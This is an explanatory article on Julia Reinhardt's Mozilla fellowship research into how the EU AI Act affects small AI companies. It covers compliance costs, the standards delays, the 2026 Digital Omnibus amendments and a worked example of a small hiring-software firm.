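# Julia Reinhardt's Mozilla fellowship research on trustworthy AI for small companies

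## Reinhardt, the fellowship and the European rules proposed in 2021

Julia Reinhardt is a privacy and technology policy consultant in San Francisco and a former German diplomat. In 2021 she was a Fellow in Residence at the Mozilla Foundation, the non-profit that owns the maker of the Firefox browser. She used the fellowship to study what European plans for "trustworthy AI" would mean for Silicon Valley companies, especially small ones. On 21 April 2021 the European Commission, the EU's executive, put those plans into a proposed law, the AI Act, which would cover AI systems across most of the economy.

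Such a law applies to a small American software firm when it sells to customers in Europe. If an imaginary twenty-person company in Oakland wanted to sell a program for ranking job applicants to an employer in Munich, it would have to complete the same checks and paperwork as a German competitor before the sale. It would have no legal department, and probably only one product over which to spread the cost.

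### From the foreign service to Mozilla

According to Stiftung Mercator, a German foundation, Reinhardt was a diplomat from 2002 to 2015, with postings in Rome, Berlin and San Francisco, and took part in the first drafting of the EU privacy rules that became the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The speaker's biography in RegHorizon's *Julia Reinhardt* also mentions outreach for Germany in the western United States. She then advised technology companies and non-profits in the Bay Area on European regulation.

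According to the same biography, the fellowship was meant to assess the "opportunities and limitations" in Silicon Valley of Europe's approaches to trustworthy AI, and what American businesses and advocacy might gain from them. MIT Technology Review, which also hosted Reinhardt as a speaker, used nearly identical words, so the description probably came from her or Mozilla. Neither biography gives a start or end date. The purpose goes beyond compliance advice, since it allows that European rules might help American companies and campaigners as well as burden them.

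### What "trustworthy AI" meant

The term came from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the Commission set up in 2018. In its ethics guidelines of April 2019 the group described trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, and listed seven requirements:

- human agency and oversight
- technical robustness and safety
- privacy and data governance
- transparency
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
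- societal and environmental well-being
- accountability

The expert group's ethics guidelines were not binding. The legal scholars Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius report in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that members also complained that industry pressure had led the group to drop terms such as "red lines" from its policy recommendations.

The European Commission included only part of this list in its draft law. In the accompanying impact assessment, it chose requirements for data, documentation, information to users, human oversight, and accuracy and robustness. It discarded separate requirements on privacy and on environmental and societal well-being. A system could therefore comply with the proposed law and still fail to meet the 2019 guidelines.

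Mozilla took the term from the expert group but wrote its own definition, which covers AI that is "demonstrably worthy of trust" and technology that considers accountability, agency, and individual and collective well-being. The definition does not mention legality, which suits an organisation that campaigns for both better products and better laws. Mozilla focused on consumer technology, from social media and search engines to lending and hiring platforms. Lending and hiring were also among the uses that the Commission wanted to regulate most strictly.

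### The April 2021 draft

Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius divide the draft's rules into four levels of risk. The Commission wanted to ban a few practices: harmful manipulation by subliminal techniques or by exploiting people's age or disability, social scoring by public authorities, and, with exceptions, live biometric identification by police in public places. For ordinary software, at the lowest level, it only encouraged voluntary codes of conduct. The next level up covers systems that require disclosure to people, such as chatbots and deepfakes.

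The heavy duties apply to high-risk systems. Some of these are safety components of products that already need an outside check, such as certain medical devices or machines. The others are stand-alone systems for listed uses in eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy. The Commission could later add uses within these areas but not new areas.

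The ranking program from Oakland falls under employment, so its maker is the provider of a high-risk system. Its work starts long before a sale:

1. It sets up a risk management process, identifies the foreseeable risks, including those of foreseeable misuse, and tests the program against thresholds that it has fixed beforehand.
2. It examines its training and test data for bias and gaps. Article 10 of the draft calls for data that are "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", though Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius point to a recital that softens this to what the system's purpose needs.
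3. It builds in automatic logs and a way for a person to overrule or stop the program.
4. It writes technical documentation for the authorities and instructions for the customer, with the accuracy to expect and the known limits.
5. It runs a quality management system, meaning written policies and procedures on thirteen subjects, from design control to the responsibilities of managers.
6. It carries out the conformity assessment, signs a declaration, affixes the CE mark familiar from toys and appliances, and registers the system in a public EU database.

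After the sale, the provider has to monitor the system, report serious incidents, and repair or withdraw the system if it breaks the rules. The employer in Munich is the deployer, which the draft called the "user", and has far fewer duties, mainly following the provider's instructions and monitoring the system.

Providers of most stand-alone systems would assess their own compliance with these requirements, with no outside check in advance. The Commission justified this by saying that the sector was young and expertise in auditing AI was only beginning to build up. The exception was remote biometric identification, which needed assessment by a notified body, usually a private certification firm, but only until official technical standards existed. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that notified bodies specific to the AI Act might never have any work.

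Self-assessment saves a small company the cost of an auditor, but the company must still work out what the rules require, such as how representative its data must be. The draft left such questions to harmonised standards, written by the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company that follows these standards is presumed to comply with the law. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius expected the real rule-making to happen in the bodies' private committees, where industry lobbying is common. The European Commission expected the first standards in 2024 or 2025, and later proposed tying the deadlines for high-risk systems to the standards' availability.

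The draft covers any provider that puts a system on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges for the system. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU if people use the system's output inside the EU. On a plain reading, it covers a recruiter who runs the Oakland program in California and sends the shortlist to Munich, even though the software stays in the United States.

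The draft gave small companies little special treatment. It defined a "small-scale provider" as a micro or small enterprise, which in EU usage means fewer than 50 staff. Providers could scale their quality management system to their size. National authorities could offer small firms priority access to regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials before a product's launch, but taking part did not exempt them from the law. Notified bodies had to consider small firms' interests when setting fees, but this did not help companies that assessed themselves. The Commission refused a general exemption because a small software company can affect millions of people.

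Mozilla, Reinhardt's host, responded to the proposal on the day it was published. Raegan MacDonald, its director of global public policy, called it "a step in the right direction" and welcomed the disclosure duties and the public register, but said that some of the safeguards and red lines "leave a lot to be desired".

### What compliance would cost

The Commission took its cost estimates from a study by CEPS, a Brussels think tank, with the consultancies ICF and Wavestone. The study multiplied the hours each duty takes by a standard wage, for an average AI system that costs €170,000 to develop. The study's team later explained and defended the figures in CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021).

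| Item | Estimate | Who pays it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data requirements | €2,763 | Provider, per system | European Commission |
| Documentation and traceability | €4,390 | Provider, per system | European Commission |
| Information for users | €3,627 | Provider, per system | European Commission |
| Accuracy and robustness | €10,733 | Only a provider that falls short of normal business practice | European Commission |
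| Human oversight | €7,764 | Deployer, as a running cost | European Commission |
| Outside review of documentation | €3,000–7,500 | Provider that needs a notified body | European Commission |
| New quality management system | €193,000–330,000, plus €71,400 a year | Provider that has none | CEPS |

The top three rows total a little over €10,000. The Commission assumed that companies would do about a third of that work anyway and estimated €6,000 to €7,000 per system. All five compliance items total about €29,000, or 17 percent of €170,000. CEPS gives that share for a company that starts from nothing.

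That percentage led to a public dispute. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft, estimated that the law would cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS replied that the centre had apparently applied the 17 percent to all AI investment. The Commission expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to be high-risk, and estimated the total cost at €100 million to €500 million. CEPS has the stronger argument, because the draft regulates particular uses of AI within an industry, not all of them. In education, for instance, it covers systems that assess students or decide on admission.

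For a single small company, the quality management system matters far more than any of this, but the Commission left it out of its total. Commission staff explained in ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is 'High Risk'* (2021) that most companies making AI systems already have one and that counting the cost would be "misleading". The impact assessment defends that assumption for two kinds of company: those whose products already undergo outside checks, and those that sell remote biometric identification. The Oakland company is neither, yet the draft requires every high-risk provider to have a quality management system. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius call such systems widespread, citing more than a million firms worldwide with certificates under the best-known standard, ISO 9001, but only 36,000 of those firms are in the IT sector. A startup of twenty people may well have no such system, and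 the low end of the CEPS estimate exceeds the €174,000 that the Commission gives as the average annual value added of a small or medium-sized firm. The rule on proportionality to size would presumably reduce the cost, but nobody had estimated by how much.

Voss (2022), a German conservative in the European Parliament, gave a higher figure of at least €400,000 for a quality management system. The Center for Data Innovation had used the same sum as an upper limit, and CEPS suspected that the Center had added a year's maintenance to the top of the set-up range. Voss had a stronger case on wages. The calculations assume €32 an hour, which industry had called too low in workshops in 2020. Bay Area engineers and lawyers cost a good deal more.

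The European Commission acknowledged that the burden would fall unevenly. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) states that small firms with high-risk systems would bear costs similar to those of large ones. In the full assessment, the Commission conceded that support measures would not completely offset these costs and that some small firms might stay out of certain high-risk markets. It also expected small firms to gain more than well-known ones from public trust in AI, because they lack an established brand. The Commission used a method to estimate the costs, but the size of this gain is a guess.

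### GDPR and the Brussels effect

Companies in California had already faced a similar European law, GDPR. It has applied since May 2018, including to firms outside Europe that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide turnover. The Commission compared the costs of the AI Act with those of GDPR, citing a survey in which 40 percent of small and medium-sized firms had spent more than €10,000 on GDPR in the first year and 16 percent had spent more than €50,000. It added that the figures are not strictly comparable, since GDPR costs fall on a company and AI Act costs on each product.

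Another weakness of the comparison is that GDPR governs how an organisation handles personal data, while the AI Act is modelled on EU product safety law, as Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius show. Much of the Act's wording comes from a 2008 decision on the marketing of products. Unlike makers of lifts and toys, most software companies are not familiar with conformity assessments and CE marks, so a firm that had learned to comply with GDPR would still have had to learn most of this. An AI company that processes personal data would also have to comply with both laws.

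GDPR was also the standard example of the Brussels effect, a term that the legal scholar Anu Bradford coined in 2012 for the spread of EU rules beyond Europe. Foreign companies that want to sell in Europe may apply EU rules to all their customers, because one version of a product is cheaper than two. Foreign lawmakers may also copy the rules. The European Commission hoped for such influence, and wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum* to the draft of using the EU's powers "to shape global rules and standards".

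It was uncertain in 2021 whether AI would follow the pattern. Better training data or a stop button is part of the product, and a company that has paid for it has little reason to remove it for American customers. Documentation and registration are easy to confine to Europe. A small company can also decline to sell there at all. The Commission considered that possibility using an example close to the Oakland one, in which recruitment software is profitable only if its provider doesn't have to prevent it from discriminating against women. It wrote that the fundamental right should prevail over the lost business in such a case, but expected such cases to be rare because the EU made up about a fifth of the world market.

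## What Reinhardt studied, published and recommended

Public accounts only outline Reinhardt's Mozilla research. Her biographies state its aim, a festival programme describes one way she planned to collect opinions, and Mozilla's bulletins list her talks and articles. None of them names a company she interviewed, reports a finding or gives a recommendation.

### The aim of the research

Reinhardt's biographies from the time of the fellowship, such as RegHorizon's, mention Silicon Valley, American businesses and advocacy, but not small companies. The emphasis on small companies comes from a later profile for the Rise of AI conference, in which Reinhardt writes that she "looked at what small AI companies across the globe can do" to prepare for new rules and put them into practice. She is describing both her Mozilla fellowship and a later one at Stiftung Mercator, so it is unclear how much of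 this work she did at Mozilla.

She then continued her work at the European New School of Digital Studies, part of the Viadrina university in Germany, where she studied how start-ups and small businesses could apply the European rules. According to an updated version of the Rise of AI profile, her work at the three institutions lasted four years in all. Reinhardt is now head of public policy for Germany at the chipmaker NVIDIA.

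Reinhardt approached the rules as a supporter. In the earlier profile she wanted small firms to apply them "so they can actually have the societal impact that we hope for", and Stiftung Mercator wrote that she wanted to keep well-meant regulation from ending up as "paper tigers". A supporter of the rules will look for obstacles that guidance or support could remove, so she may have less to say about a firm that would be better off without the law.

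### Talks and articles in 2021

Reinhardt took up the Brussels effect in March 2021, about a month before the Commission published its draft AI rules. The programme entry for her session at the annual Mozilla Festival, *Will new European AI regulation have GDPR-like impact worldwide?* (2021), includes questions about what the rules would look like and how they would guide developers outside Europe. According to the entry, GDPR had inspired privacy laws elsewhere, but not every EU technology policy has had such influence. Its questions extend well beyond companies' costs to whether the rules could reduce bias and discrimination, potentially worldwide.

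Her fellow panellists were Branka Panic, founder of AI for Peace; Nicolas Miailhe, founder of The Future Society; and Ivana Bartoletti, a privacy specialist at Deloitte. Judging by their affiliations, nobody on the panel represented a small AI company.

Reinhardt also wanted to use the session to gather material. She told the organisers that she hoped to find people interested in her fellowship who would stay in touch and "give me insights from all over the world". She planned to ask the audience questions, and wrote that she "would benefit from 30 reactions just as much as from 3". A few reactions can be useful for collecting ideas, since one developer in Nairobi or São Paulo may raise a problem that nobody in San Francisco has thought of. They could not show how common the problem is, and people who attend a Mozilla event probably care more about trustworthy AI than most founders do. The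 entry describes only what she planned and does not record how many people answered.

Besides press coverage of Reinhardt and a compliance project by the organisation ForHumanity that featured her work, the Mozilla Foundation's bulletins on its fellows list four more items from that year:

| When | Title | Form | Reinhardt's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 March or 9 April | "A non-EU perspective on EU regulations" | Data Talks podcast | Featured |
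| Spring | "Policies We Need" | Talk at EmTech Digital, MIT Technology Review's AI conference | Speaker |
| About June | "The EU's New Draft AI Law Explained" | Article on the Mozilla blog | Author, with Maximilian Gahntz |
| Summer | "What AI Regulation means for Silicon Valley" | Not stated | Featured |

The podcast has two dates because the Mozilla Foundation announced it for 31 March and a later bulletin moved it to 9 April. Both dates and the festival session were before the draft law, so Reinhardt could discuss only what the Commission was expected to propose. The explainer with Gahntz, another Mozilla fellow, is the only item in the table that Mozilla credits her with writing. Judging by its title, it is a guide to the law rather than a study of companies. "What AI Regulation means for Silicon Valley" is closest to the subject of the fellowship, but Mozilla lists it as "featuring"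 her, which could mean an interview or a panel.

After that summer, Reinhardt does not appear in five issues of the bulletin, from Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Fellowship Awards News August 2021 September 2021* (2021) to the one for January and February 2022. Mozilla did announce larger works by fellows in these issues. The one for December 2021 and January 2022 lists *Fake AI*, a 200-page anthology edited by Frederike Kaltheuner, as the outcome of an earlier fellowship. Reinhardt's absence is therefore weak evidence that Mozilla published no substantial report by her in those months, though she could have published one later or elsewhere.

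### What interviews with small firms could show

The Commission's cost estimate assumed that small AI companies already had a quality management system, but the Commission left open whether they did. Interviews would have suited that question. A researcher could ask a dozen start-ups to show their written procedures. If ten had none, the assumption would look doubtful for firms of that kind, although a dozen firms could not establish the share of companies without such a system across the industry.

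Interviews can also reveal problems that a cost model leaves out. The CEPS study priced the hours each duty takes, which assumes that a company knows which duties it has. *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), a policy paper that draws on interviews, found that small and medium-sized firms often struggle to work out which rules apply to them.

They are much weaker on cost. No company had complied with the AI Act in 2021, and its harmonised standards did not exist yet, so a founder who named a sum would have been guessing, perhaps with less information than CEPS had. Later researchers could ask about something more concrete. Kilian, Jäck and Ebel (2025), in *European AI Standards*, combined interviews at 23 organisations with an account of the draft standards at the time.

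The choice of firms matters as much as their number. Kilian and his co-authors were especially interested in start-ups and smaller firms, but they describe their interviewees as "leading" organisations and name Mistral and Helsing among them. Both are well funded, and their difficulties may differ considerably from those of a twenty-person company in Oakland with no lawyer. Reinhardt would have faced a similar problem if she had recruited through her consulting work. That work gave her access to Bay Area companies, and clients may speak more frankly to an adviser than to a stranger. But companies that pay for advice on European rules already know that the rules might apply to them, and the firms least prepared for the AI Act were probably those that didn't know this.

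In Hub France IA's *AI Act Impact Survey Report* (2022), 16 percent of the AI start-ups surveyed said they were considering giving up AI development or leaving the EU, but according to the report, its data reflect only a small fraction of European industry.

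## How the work was received and how it compares with the law and evidence of 2026

Two press articles featured Reinhardt in the months after the Commission published its draft, and one compliance project used her work. All three appear in Mozilla's bulletins, which give little beyond headlines. The entries show that others noticed her but give little information about what they learned from her.

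### Press coverage and ForHumanity's project

Forbes reported on EmTech Digital, where Reinhardt had spoken. The headline in the Mozilla Foundation's list mentions "some interesting tidbits" from the event, so the article was probably general conference coverage rather than a report on her research.

The other article, "EU Proposal Could Limit AI Use in Recruiting and Hiring", was closer to her subject. It was published by SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, and the Mozilla Foundation lists it as featuring her. The article also featured lawyers. Littler's *EU Proposal Could Limit AI Use in Recruiting and Hiring*, a notice from an employment law firm, names two of them, Michael Chichester Jr. and Jan-Ove Becker, who explained that companies must manage AI closely to avoid unintended discrimination. CHRO South Africa's *Global HR headlines* summarises what is probably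 the same article and cites a third, Amy Bird of Clifford Chance. Because SHRM's readers work for employers, which buy hiring software, the small companies that make it were not the main audience.

ForHumanity, a non-profit whose volunteers write audit criteria for AI systems, made the most practical use of her work. According to the Mozilla Foundation, ForHumanity's announcement of a crowd-sourced project on the draft law featured work by Reinhardt. ForHumanity's *EU AI Act* page dates the start of the project to 28 April 2021, a week after the Commission's proposal, but does not mention her, so the size of her contribution is unknown. The project continued after the fellowship ended. ForHumanity has followed every version of the law and now has one certification scheme for providers and another for deployers.

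Such criteria could help a company without lawyers, because they turn a broad legal duty into points that someone can check. Carrier explains in AI Data & Analytics Network's *Interview with Ryan Carrier, The Executive Director and Founder of ForHumanity* that contributors develop best practices themselves where they find no obvious legal answer, so a company that follows these practices relies partly on the volunteers' judgement. ForHumanity also wrote the schemes for independent auditors to use, and hiring one is a voluntary extra cost for companies that are allowed to assess themselves.

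### The Mercator fellowship

In her next fellowship, at Stiftung Mercator, Reinhardt moved from assessing European rules to getting companies to apply them. The foundation describes her role as connecting AI companies, the state, civil society and science. Its profile of her gives no dates for the fellowship and lists no publications from it.

### What the law now offers small companies

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and the EU has already amended it. The European Parliament approved the amending law, the Digital Omnibus, on 16 June 2026. The Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. The changes took effect on 27 July, six days before most high-risk duties were due to start.

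The European Union's adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moves the start date of the rules for listed uses such as hiring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The rules for AI in regulated products such as lifts and toys start on 2 August 2028. Lawmakers explain in the preamble that delays in preparing standards and setting up national authorities had made the compliance burden "heavier than expected".

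The Omnibus also changed the requirement for a quality management system, the largest cost in the CEPS estimates. Under the original Act, only microenterprises (fewer than ten staff) could meet parts of this requirement in a simplified way. The Omnibus extends that option to all small and medium-sized companies without partner or linked enterprises, which rules out subsidiaries of larger groups. The saving is still unknown because the Commission must still write guidelines on which elements a company may simplify, and the regulation sets no deadline for them.

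Small companies may submit the required technical documentation on a simplified form, and notified bodies must accept it. But the Commission has to produce the form first, and the regulation gives no date for that either.

Standards are also late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one harmonised standard in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. It covers quality management, the most expensive item, so companies can at least begin there.

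Regulatory sandboxes offer small companies limited help. Every member state must have at least one running, alone or jointly with others, by 2 August 2027, only four months before the duties for hiring tools begin. The Commission's AI Office may add an EU-level sandbox that gives priority to small companies, but it would admit only systems built on a general-purpose model from the same developer or corporate group, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. This would normally exclude a startup that builds on another company's language model.

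*What European Startups and SMEs Should Know* (2026), by ACT, a trade group for small developers, counts the EU sandbox among the group's successes but warns that access is "a promise, not yet a guarantee". ACT also mistakenly credits the Omnibus with widening real-world tests outside sandboxes for uses such as recruitment. According to the preamble, the original Act already allowed such tests for the listed uses, and the Omnibus extended them to regulated products.

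The Act also caps fines for small companies at a percentage of turnover or a fixed amount, whichever is lower. For a startup, the percentage will usually be far lower. Authorities must consider a small company's economic viability when they impose penalties. Small companies also pay reduced fees for outside assessments.

The Omnibus extends much of this relief to "small mid-caps", which ACT describes as companies with fewer than 750 employees and under €150 million in turnover. A startup will therefore not lose all its support when it reaches 250 staff. But a twenty-person company now shares its priority for the EU sandbox with companies that can be more than thirty times its size.

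### The Oakland company's duties

If the imaginary Oakland company sold its program to a private employer in Munich, the program would still be classified as high-risk, as it was in 2021. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives "CV-sorting software for recruitment" as an example of a high-risk system.

| Duty of the Oakland company | Under the 2021 draft | In December 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
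|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data checks, logs and human oversight | Before sale | Not yet | Before sale |
| Technical documentation | Full | Not yet | Simplified form allowed |
| Quality management system | Full, scaled to size | Not yet | Scaled to size, some elements simplified |
| Conformity assessment | By the company itself | Not yet | By the company itself |
| Support for staff's AI literacy | None | Yes | Yes |
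| Disclosure | For chatbots and deepfakes | For chatbots and AI-generated content | For chatbots and AI-generated content |

Today the company has few duties under the AI Act. It must take measures to help its staff understand AI, but it does not have to guarantee a particular level of understanding. If the program talks to applicants through a chatbot, it must tell them they are dealing with a machine. If it generates text, such as summaries of applications, the company must check whether the duty to mark synthetic content applies. For programs already on sale, a grace period for that duty ended on 2 December 2026.

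Bans already apply too. A program that only reads CVs should not breach them, but the company would have to consider the ban on emotion recognition in workplaces if it added a feature that infers applicants' emotions from video interviews.

GDPR probably matters more to the sale at present. *What US Employers Need to Know About AI Hiring Bias Laws*, a guide from the American employment law firm Fisher Phillips, warns that an AI score may count as an automated decision even if a recruiter formally approves the result. The employer in Munich will therefore want to know how the program reaches its scores, whatever the AI Act requires of its supplier.

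Germany's implementing law adds no substantive duties for providers or deployers, according to Simmons & Simmons' *The German AI Act Implementing Law*. It does settle which agency companies can ask. Euro Security's *AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Federal Network Agency, which already regulates digital infrastructure, will coordinate oversight.

To find out whether the program disadvantages applicants of a certain ethnic origin, the company may need data on ethnic origin, which GDPR protects especially strictly. The Omnibus now lets the company use such data to prepare before the high-risk duties begin, if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. The company must restrict access to the data, keep them from third parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

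From 2 December 2027 the company will have to meet nearly all the requirements in the 2021 draft. It will still assess its own compliance, so ACT's concern about a shortage of notified bodies does not apply to it. If it builds on another company's AI model, the two must agree in writing what information and technical access the supplier will provide. Authorities can fine a supplier that breaks this rule, which should strengthen a small customer's position when dealing with a large AI developer.

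#### If the program is already on sale

The company may be able to put off these duties for longer. The high-risk rules cover a system that was on the EU market before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly after that date. One lawful sale before then also exempts later copies of the same type and model. If the company sells its program to the Munich employer in October 2027, it can sell the unchanged version to an employer in Hamburg in 2028 without a conformity assessment.

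How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change, and the Omnibus sets no numerical threshold. Replacing the underlying language model might well count, but adding a button probably would not. The exemption rewards companies for launching early and leaving an old design alone, even when an update might make the program fairer. Providers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems don't change.

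### Reinhardt's concerns and the later evidence

Reinhardt wanted to prevent European AI rules from becoming "paper tigers". Her concern was reasonable, since more than five years after the draft, providers of ordinary hiring tools still have no high-risk duties to meet. But lawmakers attribute the delay to missing standards and unprepared authorities. Helping startups understand the law is useful, but it would not have solved either problem.

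In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". The hiring example supports much of this criticism, since most of the 2021 duties return in December 2027. But "cosmetic" understates the value of the simplified quality management system, which could matter a good deal to a company of twenty people if the Commission's guidelines are generous.

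*Simplifying European AI Regulation*, a 2025 study published by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, provides the best support for Reinhardt's focus on practice. Its researchers held 15 online interviews in September and October 2025 and a workshop with 15 participants in October. They chose people from civil society and from companies of various sizes, in fields including banking, health care and car manufacturing. Participants broadly supported the AI Act's aims but worried about putting it into practice, and the researchers found that overlapping EU laws were a bigger obstacle than the Act itself.

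For the Oakland company, that overlap begins with GDPR and the AI Act, which both affect how it may use applicants' data. ACT reports a similar problem and complains that the Omnibus resolves it only partly, mainly by permitting the use of sensitive data to counter bias. The Bertelsmann Stiftung warns that contradictions between laws could make it harder for companies to innovate and encourage them to look for ways around the rules.

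The Bertelsmann study can identify such problems but cannot measure how common they are, especially among small American companies. An earlier exercise by Open Loop, a policy programme run by Meta, was larger, with 62 participants from more than 50 companies. But it tested the draft law rather than the final one, and Meta has an interest in how the EU regulates AI. Neither project can show what it costs a small company to comply with the high-risk duties in practice, because those duties have not yet started.

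Some evidence also bears on the question Reinhardt raised at the Mozilla Festival, whether the AI rules would have the worldwide influence of GDPR. Fisher Phillips reports that the United Kingdom, which kept its own version of GDPR after leaving the EU, chose not to copy the AI Act and made narrower changes to existing law. The firm also advises American employers to adapt their hiring tools to each jurisdiction, which is the opposite of using one European standard for every market. One country's choice and one law firm's advice cannot settle the question, but they support her doubt more than the Commission's hopes.

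### Do the rules favour large companies?

Critics of the AI Act argue that it protects large companies, which can spread the cost of compliance over more products. The Commission conceded that some small firms might stay out of high-risk markets, which supports this argument. Hub France IA's survey of startups is weaker evidence, because it recorded what they planned to do under a law that had not yet passed.

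ACT also states that, according to Commission impact assessments, compliance for a single high-risk product costs hundreds of thousands of euros. In the 2021 estimates, only a new quality management system cost that much, and a company can use one system for several products. The distinction makes little difference for the Oakland company, which has one product, but ACT's per-product figure would greatly exaggerate the cost for a company with five.

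Supporters reply, as the Commission did in 2021, that regulation can help an unknown company win customers' trust. Fisher Phillips's advice to employers is some evidence that buyers want reassurance. It tells them not to treat AI recruiting tools as "opaque vendor products" and to understand how suppliers trained their models and monitor fairness. A small company that has done the AI Act's paperwork would have answers ready, but so would a large competitor, probably with more staff to present them. The paperwork may therefore help a careful startup compete with a careless one, but not with an established company.

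Trust also depends on who checked the product. Wolters Kluwer's *The EU Proposed Regulation on AI*, a labour-protection commentary on the 2021 draft, called self-assessment "a lower level of protection" than assessment by a notified body. An employer that shares this view may give little weight to a startup's CE mark and ask for an independent audit, perhaps under a scheme like ForHumanity's. The startup would then have to pay for an outside check, an expense self-assessment was meant to avoid.
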